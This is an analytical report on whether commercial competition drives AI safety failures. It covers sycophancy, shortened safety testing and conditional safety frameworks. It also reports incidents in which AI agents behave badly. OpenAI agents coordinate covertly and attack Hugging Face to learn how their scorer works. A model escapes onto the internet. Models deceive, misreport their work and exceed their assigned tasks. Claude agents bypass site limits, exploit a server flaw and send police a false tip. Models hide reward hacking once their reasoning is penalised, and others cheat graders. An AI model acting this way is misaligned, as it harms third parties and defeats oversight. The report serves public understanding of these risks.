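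| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

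Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although El and Zou had instructed the models to remain truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The trained Qwen also beat the untrained version in 57.5% of contests for readers' approval, where 50% would be a tie.

But Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so a model can gain popularity without lying more. The figures in El and Zou's abstract also make the tradeoff look neater than it was. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

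The results were weaker when El and Zou described the simulated readers with facts such as age and income instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour became slightly less common.

In the one task where El and Zou checked real people's preferences, people chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The simulated readers, however, saw only the competing messages, so they couldn't know that one pitch called a watch case silicone when the product description didn't mention that material. A real buyer could return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that training on real people's reactions might therefore penalize some of the lies that worked in the simulation.

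### Does it matter how a lab earns its money?

In theory, advertising creates the strongest pressure to keep people talking, because longer conversations leave room for more advertisements. Subscribers pay the same fee however long they chat, and long conversations cost the lab more in computing power. A lab that sells subscriptions therefore gains most from customers who feel attached enough to renew. Companies that pay for AI by usage usually want finished work, which flattery doesn't help them get.

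Evidence from OpenAI suggests that a lab can chase engagement even without advertising. In his "code red", Altman postponed the company's advertising plans while telling staff to make ChatGPT more popular. A large, loyal audience already helped OpenAI sell subscriptions and attract investors, and it would later be valuable to advertisers.

Subscriptions also helped keep GPT-4o available. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* describes how OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, but quickly restored it for paying customers after an outcry. Altman said in October that it harmed some users and that paying adults could keep it for the time being. OpenAI finally withdrew it in February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision said the company had found the model's harmful effects difficult to contain.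 By then, plaintiffs in 13 lawsuits had blamed ChatGPT for suicides and other harm, and their lawyers claimed credit for the withdrawal.

Selling AI to businesses can shift the harm from the people using the model to the businesses' customers. A shop that uses AI to write its advertisements doesn't want the model to flatter its own staff, but it may be happy for the model to mislead shoppers. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service for developers, OpenAI blocked their election task, but they found no comparable limits on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

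Anthropic earns most of its money from customers who pay for what they use, but its models flatter people too. In a study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, the company found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Labs with different sources of income evidently share the problem, but they also train their models differently, so comparing their products can't show how much a business model contributes to it.

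How a lab earns its money may affect how many people are exposed to such behaviour. About 6% of the Claude conversations Anthropic sampled sought personal guidance, while an internal OpenAI document put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). The two companies may have counted differently, but a lab whose customers mostly want code has less to gain from tuning its model to be a good companion.

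### Would a nonprofit lab have the same problem?

Sycophancy doesn't require a profit motive. People who rate answers make mistakes and like agreement, whether they are customers, paid contractors or volunteers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human evaluators to make answers look better without improving them. A charity that trained a model on human ratings would face those quirks too. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the problem and that solving it fully would require substantial changes to how labs develop and train models.

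AI researchers also knew about the danger of sycophancy before chatbots became a mass-market product. One researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released HH without one. A nonprofit could have made the same mistake, and might have trusted the A/B test for honourable reasons, since most people think a helpful product is one its users like.

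But commercial pressure probably made the problem worse at OpenAI. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a set of notes by ziyunli, quotes further details from the *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner and colleagues. Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement in science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so successful with users. A lab that didn't need a larger audience would have had less reason to accept that risk.

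Customers can push in the other direction when they notice a fault, but they can also protect flattery they enjoy. Users mocked HH as soon as it appeared, and one got it to say that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". The flattery embarrassed OpenAI, which withdrew HH within days. But GG, whose flattery was less absurd, remained the default for months, and many of the people most attached to GPT-4o fought to keep it.

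Labs can also reduce sycophancy without giving up their customers. Anthropic found the situations where Claude was most likely to flatter people asking about relationships and used them to create new training examples. In such conversations, its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. OpenAI said GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers also found that newer versions were safer. For example, the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence.

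These improvements came while OpenAI was still competing hard for users, so commercial pressure doesn't make flattery inevitable. But flattery hasn't disappeared. In the internal document that Infobae described in December 2026, OpenAI staff found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions about their relationships and that it gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a former partner would love them again.

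## Do labs cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

Managers choose how long to test a model, when to publish the findings and whether to delay a launch, whereas training can make a model flatter people without anyone at the lab choosing that result. Such a choice is evidence that labs cut safety work to keep up with rivals only if the lab skipped a precaution it knew how to take, and did so because of competition. Reporters and former employees have described many rushed launches, but it is harder to establish why they were rushed.

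### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Citing eight unnamed people familiar with the testing, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI hoped to launch within days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The nonprofit METR also wrote that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time.

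OpenAI was under pressure from rivals. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best, and Altman responded publicly that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Altman's remark links OpenAI's schedule to a competitor, but he said nothing about shortening the tests.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the change, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, relied on automated tests in the version published that month. OpenAI runs these tests on every model the framework covers before release, and an internal safety advisory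 group reviews the results. The group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by experts, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI may therefore miss a danger that takes experts two months to find, as some in GPT-4 did, unless the automated tests show early signs of trouble.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026 and summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI says it now wants stronger evidence, throughout training and before release, that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this slows releases. Its launches have still come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models within a few weeks in September, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. However, a lab can test several models at once, so the gap between launches doesn't show how long it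 tested each one.

### Models released before their safety reports

Labs usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on a new model's risks and test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but published no card until April 16. It said the release was experimental, although the model was already open to the public. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published a card about six weeks later, after researchers at rival labs had criticised it for not publishing one. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because it didn't consider it a frontier model.

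Anyone can check these dates, so the evidence for late reports is stronger than the evidence for shorter tests. But a late report is a less serious lapse, because the lab may still have run every test on time. Google said it had tested Gemini before release. Even so, when a report is late, outsiders can't find mistakes in the tests until people are already using the model.

The timing is also weak evidence of motive, because labs were releasing models so often in the spring of 2025 that almost any launch fell within weeks of a rival's.

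California has since made late reports riskier for labs. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. Because the law also applies to OpenAI's American rivals, a lab gains less by delaying its report. But the law doesn't specify how long labs must test a model, so they can still compete by shortening the tests.

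### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards against a dangerous capability if a rival releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

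The reasoning works best for misuse. If a would-be poisoner can get full instructions from another company's chatbot, ChatGPT's refusal protects hardly anyone and may still hinder chemistry students. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If a rival's agents break into one hospital's computers, that doesn't reduce the harm OpenAI's agents would do by breaking into another's. The condition about overall risk should rule out lowering safeguards in that case, but OpenAI would judge its own compliance.

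A lab can also easily be more protective than a rival that does almost nothing. Suppose three careful labs have clauses like OpenAI's, and a fourth company releases a powerful hacking model with no safeguards. Each careful lab could drop most of its protections and still be more protective than the fourth company. OpenAI says it included the condition of staying more protective than rivals to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition would still let labs lower their protections to slightly above the level of the most reckless competitor.

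OpenAI would at least have to tell the public if it used the clause. Another part of the framework could have a similar effect with less publicity. When the safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. A rival's careless release could therefore make an ordinary launch easier to approve. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but may redact or summarise it.

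Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This gave the lab more freedom, and it did not list conditions like OpenAI's. In early 2026, Anthropic also narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

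These clauses show that labs expect a competitor's behaviour to affect their own standards, which supports the causal claim. They don't show that any lab has lowered a safeguard for this reason. OpenAI's clause may change. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

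### What departing safety staff say

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the start of October 2026. He had worked there for about three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports on 12 frontier launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He explained his decision in an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take the care he considers necessary.

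Robinson put this down to OpenAI's culture. He described people who have succeeded through extreme confidence and assume they can solve problems as they arise. He particularly objected to iterative deployment, in which a lab releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and improves the safeguards. This method allows failures to happen, and they may become more serious as models become more capable.

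He also argued that researchers don't yet know how to ensure that much more capable models will behave well when nobody is monitoring them. He said labs need this science before they build such models, and slower launches alone wouldn't produce it.

OpenAI answered that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It added that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

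OpenAI had defended iterative deployment a few months earlier in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had let some of its staff use a model that can work on one problem for a long time, and they saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests from the failures, improved the monitoring and then restored limited access. More time with the old tests might not have exposed these problems. But OpenAI found them by giving the model to a small group of employees, so the episode supports cautious trials more than quick public launches.

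Robinson's criticism resembles one that Jan Leike made in May 2024, when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety had come second to new products. Both men saw the work first-hand and spoke under their own names, which makes them better witnesses than anonymous sources. However, people who think a company is careful enough rarely resign and write about it, so public resignations give a one-sided sample of staff opinion.

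### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's record in 2026 also includes several decisions to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| By July 20 | Failures that its tests had missed, during staff use of a long-running model | Paused access to the model and later restored some of it |
| By August 18 | The attack by its agents on Hugging Face, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | Paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
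| September 20 | A model in training had got onto the internet through a badly configured network service | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |
| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in alignment tests | Shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October |

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model was less inclined than earlier ones to give up on hard tasks, but that it deceived people more often, didn't always report its actions accurately, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive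 Than Predecessor'*. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

Jain's explanation is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't release every model it has ready, even when the model is better at some of the work customers want. It is weaker evidence that the company would put other people's safety ahead of its sales. Customers would soon have noticed an agent that lied about its work or ignored its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep it off the market. The company had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell.

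By November 20, less than eight weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in use. It described the new model's safeguards that day in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI may have fixed the faults between the two models, since labs can change a model's behaviour without rebuilding it from scratch. Either way, by being cautious it seems to have lost weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of models.

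The pauses in training are stronger evidence of restraint, because they delayed future models while OpenAI kept paying for computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the August pause gave staff time to secure the research systems and extend the monitoring. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. That is a substantial alignment tax for a company that can't get as much computing power as it wants.

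OpenAI later said that a pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported this as part of OpenAI's case for common safety standards, which gave the company a reason to stress the disadvantage. But its account matches the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, and shows that a lab will sometimes accept such a disadvantage.

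Most of these decisions followed a failure, and the Hugging Face attack had harmed outsiders. OpenAI said in August that it was raising its standards partly because its models were becoming more capable, not only because of the attack. In June, the US government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 gradually, customer by customer, because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. OpenAI's restraint may therefore partly reflect fear of regulators.

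### Why did the lab hurry?

A rushed launch close to a rival's event can have causes other than competition, even if it looks like a response to the rival. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's developer conference. OpenAI's managers may have wanted to upstage Google. They may also have believed that the model was safe and that more testing would find nothing, or they may have planned the work badly.

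Labs can also move fast out of habit. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on calv.info, a former employee wrote admiringly that the company makes decisions quickly and changes direction "on a dime". People who enjoy working this way might continue even without competitors. Robinson's account, which emphasizes confidence, fits this explanation at least as well as it fits rivalry.

Internal records could help separate these causes. If rivalry was responsible, messages might show managers moving a launch date after hearing of a competitor's plans, or mentioning the competitor when they refused more testing. If managers were too optimistic, their written risk estimates before launch would be low, and they would turn down extra tests even when no rival was about to release anything. If poor management was responsible, the records would show that nobody had scheduled the tests, or that safety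 staff learned the launch date too late.

Leaks have already provided a few such records. Altman's "code red" memo about Google shows that a competitor changed OpenAI's priorities in late 2025, although it was about ChatGPT's popularity rather than safety testing.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring out more evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that the company put growth and rapid development before safety and broke its own policies. It also alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping from its test systems. The difference matters because managers who knew about the escapes and carried on may have been in a hurry, but if they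 never saw the warnings, the problem was poor monitoring.

OpenAI replied that it had investigated the attack openly and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If the problem is that common, one company's culture can't fully explain it. But the major labs all compete with each other, so the problem could come from commercial pressure as well as from the difficulty of the science.

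No court has yet tested the allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. Messages between its managers, which would be much better evidence of their motives, are still private.

Outside evaluators may help establish the facts. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to study its models from inside the company. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may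 say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Its reports should therefore reveal more about how the models behave than about why managers chose a launch date.

Even complete records might not fully separate the effects of rivalry from those of optimism, because rivalry can make people optimistic. A manager who badly wants to launch before Google has a strong motive to believe that another week of tests would find nothing. The manager might then write messages expressing sincere confidence in the model and never mention Google.

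## How much danger would remain without commercial pressure?

Even a lab in no hurry might build unsafe AI, because it might not know how to make it safe. Some researchers consider this the main problem.

### Why patience might not be enough

Developers can't score everything they want from an AI system, so they train it on something simpler, such as whether the code it writes passes a set of tests. Sometimes a model learns to exploit flaws in the tests instead of writing good code. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined it in simple simulated worlds. Training models on the visible score reliably raised that score, but didn't make their behaviour safer by a hidden measure, and sometimes made their behaviour worse. The paper concludes that reward hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models",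 whatever the details of their training.

If that is right, a patient developer would have the same trouble, because it would also have to train on imperfect scores. It could spend longer closing loopholes, but a more capable model could find ones the developer had missed.

Researchers also don't understand well why training makes some kinds of misbehaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure the pressures that cause this, because arguments about them are still mostly qualitative.

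Engineers usually make a new technology safer by learning from its failures. That won't work if an early failure can't be undone. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that Cotra wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

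Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks developers have much more control over the danger. He argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

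The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build much more capable systems safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't, but Mowshowitz doubts that it would find out in time.

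This doubt is hard to answer because two of Amodei's three conditions depend on science as well as choice. A lab that decides to look inside its models may not understand what it finds, and it can hold back a dangerous model only if it notices the danger. However, a developer that doesn't know how to build something safely can also choose not to build it. Ignorance leads to disaster only when someone goes ahead anyway, so the technical argument still has to explain why they would.

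### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could hack. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

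OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of their ExploitGym exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

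The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Some joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

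OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. No company wanted the incident, and it didn't come from a rushed launch.

More time could still have prevented the attack. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents began leaving notes for each other during training in May and had found a way onto the internet by the end of the month. OpenAI took the shared service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but the agents found another way to use it on July 8. Without any new science, a developer in less of a hurry could have studied the earlier failures for longer, removed the impossible exercises and given each agent its own copy of the service.

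But these precautions only limit what agents can reach, and would not stop them from trying to cheat. Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A government lab would face this problem too, because it would have to let its agents try to hack to learn how well they could do it, probably with some safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did.

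The investigation also ran into technical limits. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they used AI agents, which were often unreliable. One of their main tools was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have caught any. With a few more months, people could have read more of the transcripts themselves. Greenblatt expects that investigators will eventually have good reason to suspect their AI assistants of sabotage, and extra time would help less with that.

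A milder version occurred in a mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, in which AI agents had a grader to satisfy but no customers. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reported that the lab gave 100 agents 71 unproved conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading, and news of it spread within 27 minutes. In all, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

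### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. One model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form after losing access to the copy. Another ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool and used a security flaw in the server to finish its calculations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

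In the strangest case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote as someone who had seen a person matching the suspect's description, but the page didn't describe a suspect. The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal.

Money and attention would have helped here. Haiku sent the tip on July 18, but Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28, a delay the police called unacceptable. More monitoring could have shortened that delay. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and could have done so earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new program that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. But when labs cut off internet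 access, they learn less about how agents behave online, where many customers will use them.

Persistence is harder to deal with because it also makes an agent useful. A charity's agents would have to keep trying when a web page failed to load, and they too might keep trying when they should stop.

An incident from January 2026 had more to do with faulty equipment. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its hacking exercise impossible. It tried to quit eight times but couldn't. It then found an internet connection, despite having been told it had none, and attacked another organisation's computer, apparently believing that this was part of the exercise. A working exit and a properly closed network would have prevented the attack at very little cost. Anthropic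 said many of these behaviours had changed considerably in later models.

The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. Because these companies are all commercial, we can't infer from that number how often a nonprofit's agents would misbehave.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

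Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning during one small training run, which wasn't part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were about 46 unmentioned hacks at the end for every 11 at the start.

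A more careful review might have caught the mistake before training began. But a lab with plenty of time could do the same thing deliberately. If its model often wrote about cheating, penalizing that writing would seem like an obvious remedy, and the lab's monitors would then report fewer problems. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes earlier research in which heavy penalties on undesirable reasoning led models to conceal their intentions.

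Google now avoids training models directly against its monitors, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Labs could adopt this rule only after someone had discovered the danger of such training. Commercial pressure still matters, because a lab in a hurry has more reason to ignore the rule when training against the monitors would make its test results look better.

### Does more effort make models safer?

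Labs can reduce some kinds of misbehaviour. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety, measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time. Models from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Moonshot and others cheated at least 10% of the time.

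All these companies compete for customers, so competition alone can't explain the gap. Some may know less about preventing cheating or put less effort into it. Either way, the worst models are less safe than existing methods allow. Even at the lowest cheating rate, an agent with 1,000 opportunities to cheat would take about eight of them. Models that recognise when they are being tested may also behave worse outside tests.

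New failures also appear after labs fix old ones. Anthropic's alignment researchers note substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, but their newer case studies include agents that altered records, hid changes to code and coached a human colleague. The researchers collect these cases so that labs can measure similar failures and design safeguards against them. Both tasks are much harder when nobody has seen that kind of failure yet, whatever the lab's budget.

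### How science and incentives combine

Research can make a precaution acceptable to a company by preserving more of the model's performance. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained in the ordinary way cheated on coding tasks up to 49.8% of the time. Penalising the model heavily for changing during training suppressed the cheating, but left its accuracy within three points of where it started, so the training achieved very little. A new method called PPR cut cheating to almost zero while keeping most of the improvement in accuracy. Under the same incentives, a company with strong rivals might reject the heavy penalty but adopt PPR.

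Technical knowledge determines how much work it takes to reach a given level of safety, and incentives determine how much of that work a lab does. Suppose a new model has an 80% chance of causing a serious accident, and each round of safety work halves that risk. A lab would spend three months on this work if it had rivals and nine if it didn't. The table shows the remaining risk.

| | If each halving takes 30 months | If each halving takes 3 months | If each halving takes 1 month |
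|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with rivals | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| Lab without rivals | 65% | 10% | 0.2% |

If each halving of the risk takes three months, removing the rivals cuts it from 40% to 10%. A discovery that shortened each halving to one month would reduce the risk by the same amount for a lab that still had rivals. Commercial pressure and technical ignorance each seem to account for 30 of the 40 percentage points, which adds up to more than the whole risk. The question of which matters more has no answer in this case, because fixing either would remove most of the danger.

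If each halving takes 30 months, removing the rivals lowers the risk by only ten percentage points, and people who blame the science are mostly right. But a lab without rivals could also use the extra time to find faster methods, which would make every later month of safety work more valuable.

Nobody knows how long it takes to halve the danger from a real AI system. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled a lab that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit without falling more than a year behind schedule. In his main scenario, the lab has to cut the danger from its final model by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. If it used all its computing for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take about 17 months.

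The lab has 30 months in total and needs part of that time to develop the model. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both requirements. His figures come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### What would replace profit?

Without the profit motive, developers could still have strong reasons to hurry. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei suggests, so he finds Amodei's reason less persuasive. But a government that took over the labs would probably worry more about foreign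 rivals than the labs' current owners do.

The American atomic bomb project had no customers, and began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, it was clear that Germany wouldn't, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, but scientific ambition mattered too. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it.

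The Manhattan Project did take one extreme risk seriously. Its physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and they could conclude from established theory that it couldn't. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a very capable model will behave.

Governments can also cut corners to meet a schedule. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had advised against it because of the cold, and all seven people on board died. A presidential commission found that NASA had been under relentless pressure to fly more often. However, the contractor's managers, who overruled their engineers, also had a commercial reason to please NASA, their customer.

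State projects may also be harder for outsiders to check. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Anthropic took over two months to find and report a false police tip, but it then published an account.

A nonprofit might race because it distrusts its rivals. In May 2015, several months before OpenAI began as a nonprofit, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger depends on how much each team minds losing, whatever the reason. People who believe the future depends on who wins may mind losing more than people who would only lose money.

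Still, AI developers would have much less money without the prospect of profit. Few charities could afford the computing power needed for frontier models. Even the nonprofit investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided free. Capabilities would probably improve more slowly without paying customers, which would leave more time for safety research, unless governments funded the race themselves.

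## When does the market reward safety?

The customers who fund the AI race can also make it safer, because they don't want models that give wrong answers or damage their files. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, takes this view. When a moderator at Stanford asked her whether safety conflicts with revenue, she said that it's "really good for business to be safe" (The Stanford Daily, *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*). She acknowledged a tension over how quickly to deploy more capable models.

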